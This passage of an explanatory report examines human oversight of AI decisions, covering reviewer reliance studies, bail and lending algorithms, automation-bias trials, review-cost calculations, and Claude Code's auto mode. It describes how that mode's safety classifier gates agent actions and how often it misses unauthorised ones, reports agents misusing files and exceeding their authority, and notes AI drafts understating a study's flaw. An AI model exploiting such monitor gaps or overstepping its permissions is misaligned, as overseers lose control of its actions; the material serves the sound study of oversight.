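They also make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. Pairing the two doesn't always help there. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, in which an AI outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy. Showing the radiologists its output did not improve their performance on average, because they gave it too little weight. The advice helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and did harm when the AI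 was unsure.

In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI. They describe the results as mixed, often with no clear reason why a tool helped in one place and not in another. A hospital would therefore have to make the comparison with its own staff and software.

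### When nobody sees the right answer

These comparisons need a right answer for each case, but a lender learns whether an applicant will repay only if it makes the loan. Similarly, a court that detains a defendant never learns whether he would have returned for trial. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) called this the selective labels problem, because people's decisions determine which outcomes are observed.

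In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls the problem from his work for a company testing software for very small loans. When the software would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, the repayment record showed which decision was right, but when it would have approved a loan that an officer had refused, there was no repayment record to check.

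Suppose an AI recommends 80 loans, an officer refuses 10 of them, and 7 of the other 70 borrowers default. The lender can't tell how many of the 10 refused applicants would have defaulted, so without the officer there could have been anywhere from 7 to 17 defaults. The officer may have prevented ten losses, turned away ten good customers, or done some of each. A low default rate among approved loans doesn't show that the refusals were good decisions, because an officer can achieve a low rate by refusing nearly everyone.

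If officers receive applications at random, the lenient officers' records include repayment outcomes for the kinds of applicants that strict officers refuse. Lakkaraju and colleagues use these outcomes in a method they call contraction. Suppose a lenient officer approves 90 of 100 applicants, and a strict officer approves 70 of another 100. The software ranks the lenient officer's 90 borrowers by risk and drops the riskiest 20, leaving 70 with a repayment record. If 5 of them defaulted, compared with 8 of the strict officer's 70, the software chose better at the same level of strictness. The method needs random assignment, and it works poorly if even the most lenient officer refuses many people.

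A lender can also choose at random which applications officers decide with the AI's advice. Suppose 1,000 applicants go to each group, with these invented results:

| | Without the AI's advice | With the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants refused | 300 | 250 |
| Borrowers who defaulted | 50 | 60 |
| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | *N* − 50 | *N* − 60 |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 350 − *N* | 310 − *N* |

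*N* is the number of people in each group who would default if everyone got a loan. Nobody knows *N*, but it cancels out when you subtract one column from the other. The advice led officers to refuse 40 fewer good customers and to lend to 10 more people who defaulted. The lender can decide whether that is a good trade-off.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result. The result requires large groups, because random assignment makes *N* equal only on average. It also requires that the advice affect repayment only through the officer's decision. This would not hold if officers told borrowers about the AI's doubts and the borrowers then tried harder to repay. For the AI alone, the design gives only upper and lower limits, because officers refuse some people the AI would have accepted. The more often they do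 this, the further apart the limits are.

To measure the AI alone more exactly, the lender could let the AI's decisions take effect without review for a random sample of applications. Subtracting as before, the lender could then compare defaults and refusals in the sample with those in reviewed applications to see what the overrides achieve. This requires no assumptions about the officers' skill, but it exposes some people to errors that a reviewer might have caught. A lender can absorb a few bad loans, but a court could hardly justify jailing people on unreviewed decisions to measure an algorithm's performance. The legal safeguards for solely automated decisions would also apply to everyone in the sample.

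An expert panel can judge the cases without outcomes, preferably without seeing what the AI or the reviewer decided. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes using experts' consistent judgements to fill in some of the missing data. This assumes that experts who agree are right, which is reasonable for checking a payslip but less so for predicting whether a stranger will commit a crime, because the experts may share a mistaken belief.

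### Judges who override an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used differences between judges to study 37,855 bail cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention, and one of 62 judges then decided. Defendants were assigned to judges almost at random, depending on who was working when the case came in. The judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, but 54% of recommendations for detention.

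The law required judges to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low, where misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended. A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, however well she judges risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if she had instead released the 80% with the algorithm's lowest risk scores.

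Judges had jailed some of those defendants, so the researchers had to estimate how many would have misbehaved if released. Suppose, with invented figures, that judges who release 80% of low-scoring defendants see misconduct by 10% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see misconduct by 11%. Extending that trend to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 12% for the whole group. This assumes that judges see similar defendants and that the trend continues. The second assumption is plausible here because many judges released nearly all low-scoring defendants, so the trend did not have to be extended far. Without this method, the researchers could only have said that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm, the range they got by assuming that none or all of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved.

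Angelova and colleagues estimate that judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, a figure also reported in the 2025 version in the *Review of Economic Studies*, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random ones.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, and for similar-looking defendants, so override rates would not have identified them. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after a case in which another defendant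 had committed serious violence while on release. But the estimates were too imprecise to rate any individual judge reliably.

Judges may also have had aims that the measure left out. A judge who worried more about violence than about missed court dates could look worse than she was. However, the results were similar when the researchers counted each type of misconduct separately. Public pressure did not seem to make overrides more accurate. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges followed recommendations to detain much more often just before re-election, but misconduct changed little.

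A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was less favourable to the algorithm. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 hearings. In about half of them, chosen at random, the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation on whether to require cash bail. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 25% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. The algorithm alone would have tended to do worse than the judge, particularly by requiring cash bail from more people who would not have offended.

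Part of the disagreement between the two studies may come from how they compare people with algorithms. In the Wisconsin hearings where the judge received no advice, the algorithm would have required cash bail in 36% of cases, and the judge required it in 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues count this harshness against the algorithm, while Angelova and colleagues remove it by holding the release rate fixed. An organisation needs the Wisconsin kind of comparison if it would have to use an AI's recommendations unchanged, but a comparison at equal release rates is more useful if it could make the AI more lenient.

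### Gates in AI-run social science

Human gates appear to have helped in a social science experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which AI agents carried out studies from the research question to the draft paper. In one version, a researcher had to approve the question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the decision to publish, while fixed code processed the data and did the calculations. In the other, the same AI model worked through every stage without gates and wrote its own code. Critical failures occurred in 72 of 100 runs without gates and 16 of 100 with gates and fixed code.

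One study in the gated version tested whether a rural health insurance scheme in China had reduced inflammation, using city residents for comparison. A statistical check showed that the two groups already had different trends before the scheme began, so a later difference could not be attributed to the insurance. Early AI drafts understated this problem, but the researcher at the final gate refused to approve the paper.

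A smaller experiment separated the effect of the gates from that of the fixed code, with 20 runs of each combination. Adding gates reduced failures from 70% to 45% without the fixed code, and from 35% to 20% with it. The second reduction, from 7 failures to 4, could easily be due to chance.

The main result also depends on what counts as a failure. A run failed only if the output that went forward contained a critical defect, so when a researcher refused a flawed study at a gate, Zhu and colleagues counted this as a success. That makes sense if the aim is to keep unreliable claims out of print. But a researcher who refused every study would have a failure rate of zero, and the paper doesn't report how many sound studies the gates turned away. The assessors were not supposed to know which version they were judging, but a record that ended with a refusal at a gate would have revealed it.

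Other figures in the paper allow a partial correction. With gates and fixed code, 35% of runs lacked a credible method for establishing cause, but only 16% counted as failures, so the failure rate leaves out defects in at least 19 of the 100 runs. If success means producing a sound study, at most 65% of runs succeeded in this version, compared with 28% in the other version. That could still be a large improvement. A benefits office would need this stricter count, because after a caseworker blocks a wrongful refusal, the applicant is still waiting for a decision.

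### Measuring appropriate reliance

Counting mistakes shows whether a gate helps, but not whether reviewers follow the AI too often or in the wrong cases. Researchers usually call reliance on an AI appropriate if a person accepts its good advice and rejects its bad advice, and they measure the two separately. At a review gate, the share of good advice accepted is 1 − *f*, and the share of bad advice rejected is *h*.

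However, a reviewer who accepts a correct decision might have reached it without the AI. If the log contains reviewers' first views, the office can limit its check to cases where the reviewer and the AI initially disagreed. The invented caseworker from the section on records disagreed with the AI in 20 cases and switched to its answer in 15, including 9 in which it was wrong. Suppose that each case had two possible answers, and that the AI was also wrong in 3 of the 5 cases where she kept her own. She then accepted the AI's answer in 6 of the 8 cases where it was right and 9 of the 12 where it was wrong, which is 75% in both groups.

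Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that the usual definition of appropriate reliance judges people with hindsight. If an AI is right 98% of the time and nothing in the file suggests a mistake, accepting its answer is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. They also object that the definition treats a close call the same as an obvious blunder. They instead define reliance as how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree, then separately measure the loss from following it too often or too rarely and the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

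For the caseworker's 20 disagreements, the calculation needs these figures:

| How she could settle the 20 cases | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 8 |
| Always keep her first view | 12 |
| What she did, switching in 15 cases | 9 |
| Switch in 15 cases, chosen perfectly | 13 |
| Switch only when the AI is right | 20 |

The baseline is the better of the two fixed policies, with 12 correct, and she has to beat it for the combination to be worthwhile. The benchmark is the best possible result, 20. Guo and colleagues call the gap between 20 and 13 reliance loss, because she switched so often that even perfect choices about when to switch would have given her only 13. The gap between 13 and her actual score of 9 is discrimination loss, which comes from switching in the wrong cases. Switching less often would not by itself recover all seven cases of reliance loss, since she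 would also have to know when to switch. Until she can tell good advice from bad, she would do best to keep her first view every time.

A benchmark of 20 assumes that a person can always tell from the evidence who is right, which is rarely true. Guo and colleagues use this kind of hindsight calculation as an upper estimate. They get a lower estimate by grouping similar cases and asking what someone could have learned from each group as a whole.

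Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The pairs did better than either alone but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people follow the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agree that people followed it too often, but find that this caused little of the loss, most of which came from following it on the wrong questions. Lowering people's general trust in the AI would therefore have helped little, but telling them where it tends to fail might have helped more.

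In another experiment, people had to spot fake hotel reviews, and the AI was far better at it. Even someone who always chose correctly between the AI's answer and the person's own would have scored only slightly higher than the AI alone. An office that finds its reviewers aren't improving decisions should calculate how much perfect choices would have helped before it blames them, because the possible improvement may have been very small.

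## Finding out why reviewers approve too readily, and changing their task

A low detection rate can have several causes. A caseworker may have too little time, lack the evidence or skill to spot the error, expect trouble if she overrides the AI, or defer to it. Each cause needs a different remedy. For example, training won't help a caseworker who missed an error because she didn't have the payslip that would have revealed it.

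### A test for each cause

Missing evidence is the easiest cause to check, because the office can use errors it has already planted. Suppose reviewer B missed 14 of 20 planted errors. For each miss, someone opens the saved copy of B's screen and looks for the fact that contradicts the AI. If that fact was missing from both the screen and the pages it linked to in 5 of the 14 cases, B caught 6 of the 15 errors that were visible, or 40% instead of 30%. That is still poor, but the software or the file caused those five misses.

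Software developers often have to approve actions without the evidence they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, and points out that an approval prompt shows a command but not what the command will do. For example, an agent asks to run an ordinary build command on a project that contains a malicious component, which then reads the user's private login key and alters their settings. A developer could read the prompt carefully and still see nothing wrong. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that records each command's effects and holds changes back until the user accepts them. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents used this system to notice and undo the damage themselves. This doesn't show how many errors a person would catch from the same record.

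To test whether reviewers need more time, the office can vary the caseload. Over 20 working days, each of its six caseworkers gets 60 files a day on ten days and 30 a day on the other ten, in random order. The office plants one error in every 30 files, because planting one a day would make errors twice as common on the quiet days, and people find common errors more easily. This provides 120 planted errors at the high caseload and 60 at the low one. If the lower caseload raises the share of planted errors caught from 50% to 72%, the office has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The drawback is that the office reviews a quarter fewer files that month.

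Hiding the AI's answer tests for both skill and deference. On the quiet days, the office hides it for a random half of the files, and the caseworker decides those files from the documents alone. The table gives invented detection rates for three caseworkers.

| Main problem | 60 files a day | 30 files a day | 30 files a day, AI's answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time | 40% | 75% | 78% |
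| Too little skill | 40% | 43% | 42% |
| Deference, or fear of overriding | 40% | 44% | 77% |

The second caseworker has the time and the evidence but still can't find the errors, so she needs training or easier cases. The third finds most of the errors when she doesn't know what the AI decided. She may defer to the AI when she sees its answer, or she may trust her own judgement but fear her manager's reaction if she overrides the AI. The result would be the same in both cases, because a decision made with the AI's answer hidden doesn't count as an override, so nobody can hold it against her.

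To tell these explanations apart, the office can trace what happened after past overrides. Suppose supervisors reversed 15 of the last 50 overrides, and a blind check finds that the caseworker was right in 11 of those 15. Reviewers in that office have good reason to think overriding is pointless. The office should also check how much extra work each override took and whether anyone mentioned overrides in an appraisal. After a planted case, it can ask the caseworker what she noticed before telling her the answer. If she saw the duplicated wage and approved the refusal anyway, she doesn't need help finding errors.

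### What developers say they do

Asking reviewers is quicker than testing them, and two studies from 2026 asked people who approve the actions of coding agents. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. An office that checked only how carefully its staff examined the finished work would miss these approvals.

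In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve actions without close review. This suggests that awareness alone isn't much protection. It doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, because heavy users may hear about more incidents. The sample doesn't represent developers in general, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many because the respondent had finished too quickly.

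For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely people checked an agent depended on how much they trusted it, how important the task was, how much time they had and what could go wrong. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference. They also cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work and explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the agent's authority.

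Answers like these suggest which causes to test first, but they can't replace the tests. Salerno and colleagues mention eye-tracking research that found people reviewed code differently from how they said they would.

### Judging before the AI's answer appears

If reviewers defer to the AI, an obvious remedy is to have them decide before they see its answer. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 people, described in the paper as physicians although 18 were final-year medical students. They classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, after reading that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the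 AI's answer before giving their own, while the other half answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs.

Judging first did not improve accuracy overall. The AI was wrong on all of the last ten recordings, so the share that people got right in that block is also their detection rate. It was 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first and 52% for those who judged first. Based on the standard deviations in the paper, the 95% confidence interval for this 12.5-point gap is about −2 to 27 points. Judging first may therefore have done no harm, but it is unlikely to have improved detection in that block by more than about two points.

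Among people who judged first, the initial answers, given before they saw the AI's, were about equally accurate in all four blocks. Their final answers got worse as the AI did, so many of them must have given up correct answers. Schlicker and colleagues found that participants lost confidence in themselves sooner than they lost trust in the AI, and suggest that the advertised 96% may have led them to doubt what they heard. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable.

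The experiment was an extreme case. Real systems rarely decline so fast, and for the last ten recordings the researchers deliberately paired the sound with a picture from a different recording. Assessing a heart murmur also takes fine judgement, and a caseworker who has found a duplicated wage on a payslip may hold to her view more firmly. But *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), described in the previous section, used richer medical cases and also found no advantage in judging first.

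First views are still useful as a measurement, because Schlicker and colleagues needed them to show that people were abandoning correct answers. The researchers also suggest that judging first, although it takes extra time, may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, but they did not test this.

### Explanations and written reasons

An AI's explanations can make reviewers defer to it more. In a field experiment reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 people screened 48 entries to a global health ideas competition. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail an entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Across 3,002 decisions, the rationales made people more likely to follow the AI but did not improve their decisions. Both groups with AI help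 did better than people working alone, so the finding is evidence only against adding the rationales.

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, found the effect on subjective criteria. On these, people followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale, and experts were affected as much as non-experts. On objective criteria, a rationale made little difference to how often people followed the AI. By analogy, a fluent explanation might do little harm when a caseworker is checking an income limit, but could sway her when she is judging "exceptional hardship". iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* goes further, reporting that explained recommendations may lead to worse decisions than unexplained ones. However, the published abstract reports no overall loss of quality, only a sign that explanations may lead people to reject more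 unconventional ideas with high potential.

GPT-4 produces its rationale in the same way as its recommendation, so a convincing rationale isn't independent evidence that the recommendation is right. Explanations may have other uses. Digital Health Insights describes a study in which explanations did not make physicians significantly more accurate, but did make the physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. That could help at a gate where unsure reviewers can pass a case to a colleague.

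Explanations that make the AI's answer easier to check seem more promising. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. An explanation that points the caseworker to the two payroll entries for March is easier to check than a paragraph about the applicant's "overall income profile", because she can compare the entries with the payslip.

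Asking the reviewer to write a reason is a different remedy, and none of these experiments tested it. It might work because a caseworker who must name the document that supports her approval has an incentive to open it. But she could also paste the same sentence into every file. An office could require reasons on a random half of its files and compare how often reviewers catch errors in each half, while checking the reasons for identical wording.

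### Warnings about particular cases

One randomised trial directly supports the use of warnings. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on the average rating from three other AI models. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in marked the answers. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

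The researchers call the warnings a nudge, but the traffic light also gave physicians new information, since it amounted to a second opinion from three models. The treated group got both the traffic light and the accuracy figure, so the trial can't show whether the figure helped. Schlicker and colleagues suspected that a similar figure had made people trust their AI too much.

Half the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so a red light was far more useful there than it would be at most gates. As an invented example, suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong decisions and 10% of correct ones. If half of all decisions are wrong, 89% of red lights are justified, but if only 2% are wrong, that share falls to 14% and reviewers may learn to ignore the warnings. A green light could also mislead reviewers if the models that set it make the same mistakes as the AI under review. The trial therefore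 supports using warnings for diagnostic reasoning where errors are frequent, and an office where errors are rare would have to run its own trial.

### Training and rotation

General training about AI has not fully protected physicians from its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They then worked through six cases and could consult GPT-4o. Those whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those whose version had none. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial doesn't show whether training reduced the errors' effect on scores.

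Skill in the task itself may matter more. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, those with more training had about 90% lower odds of being swayed by the AI's estimates. Twenty people are too few to estimate the size of this effect precisely, and they read descriptions of scans instead of the scans. Expertise probably lowers the risk without removing it, since wrong advice also misled the experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment described at the start.

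If a caseworker fails the unaided test, the office should give her practice on the kinds of error she missed, then show her the answers. Laboratory work by Becker and colleagues supports this kind of feedback for finding rare objects in images, but it is less certain that it helps people compare documents.

Rotating reviewers between tasks is also plausible but unproven. The study of reviewers on GitHub recommends it to counter habit but doesn't test it. Rotation might help where attention fades during a session, as it may have among Anthropic's testers, but achieve little in work like English breast screening, where detection didn't decline. A caseworker who moves to a different kind of case every week also has less time to learn what a faulty payroll record looks like. An office could test rotation by switching reviewers' tasks after a randomly chosen number of files and checking whether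 detection recovers.

### Paying people to stay attentive

Rewards for accuracy have had some effect in experiments, such as the one with Indian loan officers described earlier. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* describes less encouraging experiments, not yet peer reviewed, in which people answered questions about small visual details in films. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. People working alone answered 27.5% of them correctly, while those with access to the AI answered 9.2% correctly. Small rewards for correct answers and penalties for wrong ones made people more cautious but did not remove the effect.

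Pay can also give people a reason not to check whether an AI is fair. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders who could see an AI's predictions of default. When explanations showed that the AI marked down women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. A benefits office that paid caseworkers only for avoiding overpayments might similarly discourage them from asking whether a refusal was fair.

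Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that people become harder and more expensive to motivate as AI gets more reliable, because its failures are rare and unpredictable. Their argument is summarised in the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Dell'Acqua's earlier model, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, similarly predicts that better AI can worsen the combined results of people and AI, because people have less reason to make an effort.

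A simplified calculation, which is not Bastani and Cachon's own model, shows how the cost can rise. Suppose a proper check costs a caseworker effort worth £1 to her, and she catches 80% of errors if she checks and none if she doesn't. If the office sees only whether a file later causes trouble, it can reward her only for files that don't. Checking raises the chance of a trouble-free file by *q* × *h*, so the bonus for each such file must be at least

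£1 / (*q* × *h*)

The bonus would be £62.50 per file at an AI error rate of 2%, and £125 at 1%. Reviewers would earn it on nearly every file, whether or not they checked, so the scheme would be far too expensive.

An office that can see which errors she catches could instead pay her £62.50 per catch, which averages only £1 per file at a 2% error rate. If the error rate halved, the bonus would have to double, but the average would still be £1. Her pay would then depend more on luck, because even a careful caseworker could go weeks without an error to find. Planted errors reduce this problem because the office controls how often they appear. If the AI's error rate fell to 0.2%, the bonus would have to be £625 per catch, but with one planted error in every 60 files it could be about £67. The office would also have to deduct something for wrong overrides, or she could earn the most by overriding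 everything.

This calculation assumes caseworkers care only about money, but most of them probably also care about the applicants. It also doesn't help a reviewer who lacks the evidence or skill to find an error.

### Trying a remedy on real work

An office should first test any remedy on a random half of the files, planting correct decisions as well as wrong ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new warning raises detection from 50% to 70% but also raises wrong overrides from 2% to 6%. In 10,000 decisions with 200 errors, reviewers would catch 40 more errors but overturn 392 more correct decisions. If a missed error costs £500 and a wrong override costs £100, the office would save £20,000 and lose £39,200. The warning would have looked like a success in a trial that planted only errors.

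## Using the results to redesign the gate

After a few months of tests, a benefits office may have found faults in its AI, rules, workload and reviewing. Each fault needs a different change, and retraining the reviewers would fix only some of them.

| Finding | Change to try | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overrides cluster on one kind of case | Repair the AI, or the data it uses, for those cases | Whether the AI is wrong more often on that kind, or the kind is just common |
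| Most reviewers disagree about the same rule | Rewrite the rule and add examples | Whether they all looked at the same evidence |
| Reviewers find errors when they have time but miss them when busy | Send fewer cases, hire reviewers or slow the AI down | Whether detection rises at a lower caseload |
| Reviewers still miss errors after the office has improved their task | Add a second reviewer or an automated check, or stop automating that decision | Whether the alternative catches the errors they miss |
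| A random sample contains very few errors | Review a sample instead of every case | Whether the sample is big enough to rule out a costly error rate |

Repairing the AI also helps people whose files no reviewer sees. Suppose that 24 of the 60 correct overrides in a month involve wages counted twice, although files with two payroll entries for the same month make up only 5% of the queue. The AI is clearly worse at these files, so the office should correct how the AI reads payroll data and send all such files to a reviewer until the repair works. The office should also look for clusters among the errors that appeals and random checks revealed.

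### Recalculating which cases deserve a review

Under the break-even rule from the section on routing, a case deserves a review if its chance of error is above

*q*\* = (*fW* + *c*) / (*hK* + *fW*)

An office that has just opened its gate has to guess the detection rate *h* and the wrong-override rate *f*. In an invented example, the office assumes 80% and 2%, and a missed error (*K*) costs £2,000, a wrong override (*W*) £200 and a review (*c*) £10. The threshold is then 14/1,604, or about 0.9%. Planted cases later show that reviewers catch only 30% of errors, which raises the threshold to 14/604, or about 2.3%.

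By this rule, the office should now stop reviewing cases with a 0.9% to 2.3% chance of error. Reviewing a case with a 2% chance loses £1.92 on average with these reviewers, but would gain £18.08 if they caught 80% of errors. Over 10,000 such cases, dropping the reviews would save about £19,000, while restoring detection to 80% would make them worth about £181,000. Repairing the review is better than dropping it if the repair costs less than about £181,000.

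Poor detection loses the office even more money on cases above the threshold. When a case has a 10% chance of error, a review is worth about £46 at a detection rate of 30% and £146 at 80%, a difference of £100 per case. Reviewing fewer low-risk cases won't recover any of that unless reviewers use the extra time to find more errors.

The new threshold is also uncertain. If the 30% comes from 6 catches in 20 planted errors, the confidence interval for *h* runs from 15% to 52%, which puts the threshold between 1.3% and 4.6%. Dropping a class of cases before planting more errors would be rash.

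If detection stays at 30% after the office has improved the evidence, time and training, a second reviewer may help with the riskier cases. Two people who each catch 30% of errors, and whose mistakes are unrelated, would together catch 51% if an override by either one counts. They would also overturn about 4% of correct decisions. At the costs above, the second review is worth adding only when the chance of error is more than about 3.3%. The second reviewer will catch fewer extra errors if both people overlook the same kinds, as colleagues with the same training and screen may well do. An automated check, such as software that adds up the payslips and compares the total with the payroll record, might catch errors they miss. The office could also have caseworkers decide these cases from the documents, without a proposal from the AI, but this makes sense only if they did better in the test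 that hid the AI's answer.

When errors are very rare, the office can replace full review with a sample. At the original threshold of 0.9%, it would need about 340 random files with no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below the threshold. If the people checking those files miss one error in five, it would need about 430. For a decision that could lead to someone losing their home, with *K* at an invented £50,000, the threshold falls to 0.035% and the number of error-free files needed rises to about 8,600. Few offices could check that many, so most should keep reviewing such decisions in full. Where the office does switch to sampling, the decisions outside the sample become solely automated in law and need the corresponding safeguards.

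### Slowing the AI when reviewers fall behind

If reviewers are good at finding errors but have too many files, the office can cap the number each of them handles. The effect of the cap depends heavily on what happens to the remaining files. In the invented trial in the previous section, caseworkers might catch 50% of planted errors at 60 files a day and 72% at 30. If a tenth of the files contain errors, a caseworker with 60 files misses 3 of 6. With a cap of 30, she misses about 0.8 of the 3 in her files. If the other 30 files go out unreviewed, their 3 errors bring the total missed to about 3.8. If those files wait for review or go to another caseworker with the same cap, the total is about 1.7.

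A cap therefore works best when it also holds back the AI, as the workload limits proposed in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* would. To tell when the load is too high, an organisation tracks how long approvals have been waiting, how many approvals each reviewer gives per hour and how long each one takes. It also tracks escalations, overrides and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. The benefits office might pause routine checks of existing claims once the oldest file has waited three days, and resume them when the wait falls below one day. It would keep processing new applications, because a family without money can't wait for the queue to clear.

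To set the maximum, the framework suggests working out the right answers to past cases with ample time, then comparing them with what reviewers catch at their normal workload. It also recommends giving reviewers the authority to pause a workflow or reverse actions that have not yet taken full effect. Without that authority, a caseworker who sees the same fault in ten files has to reject them one at a time while the AI produces more.

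### How Claude Code replaced most of its approval prompts

Anthropic made a larger change to Claude Code, the coding agent in the experiment with 1,053 testers. By default, the agent used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. On 24 March 2026 the company released a research preview of auto mode, which gives most of these decisions to an automated check (Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026)). Users accepted 93% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and in August Anthropic gave a figure of 97%.

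A high approval rate would be reasonable if nearly all the commands were harmless, and Anthropic accepts that most probably are. It also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, but users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which is seldom the case with a routine command. Either way, a plan is a useful place for a gate, because one rejection can prevent dozens of unwanted actions.

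Many users had already weakened the gate themselves. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Without an automated check, these users would often have had no check at all.

Anthropic had other reasons too. Prompts interrupt people and keep the agent from working alone for hours at a time. Business users who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests, although they may have been more active to begin with. The check also blocked far more dangerous commands than the testers did in the company's experiment.

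In the design that Anthropic describes, the agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without a check. Most other actions go to an AI classifier, which first makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking. If it objects, it considers the same action again, this time reasoning step by step. The second look greatly reduces false alarms but lets more danger through:

| | Quick decision only | With the second look |
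|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |

The classifier sees the user's requests and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't sway it. When it blocks something, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the run if no user is present. The user may be in the habit of approving, but the repeated blocks are a good reason to be suspicious.

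Auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, a later version also made it the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on other plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the product on 12 November, lists exceptions that still start with manual approval, including non-interactive runs and a configuration for American health-privacy rules.

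Anthropic still advises users to review for themselves any high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that a business depends on). Its engineers wrote earlier that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. A benefits office that adopted a similar check could build this exception into its software, so that nobody has to remember to switch modes before a high-stakes decision.

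### Independent tests and criticism

The check did much worse in a test designed to be difficult. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which permitted and forbidden targets were easy to confuse. For example, a user asks the agent to cancel an old job, but other people have jobs with similar names. The agent attempted 253 changes, and auto mode let through 81% of the unauthorised ones. Even among the actions it examined, auto mode missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the permitted ones. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

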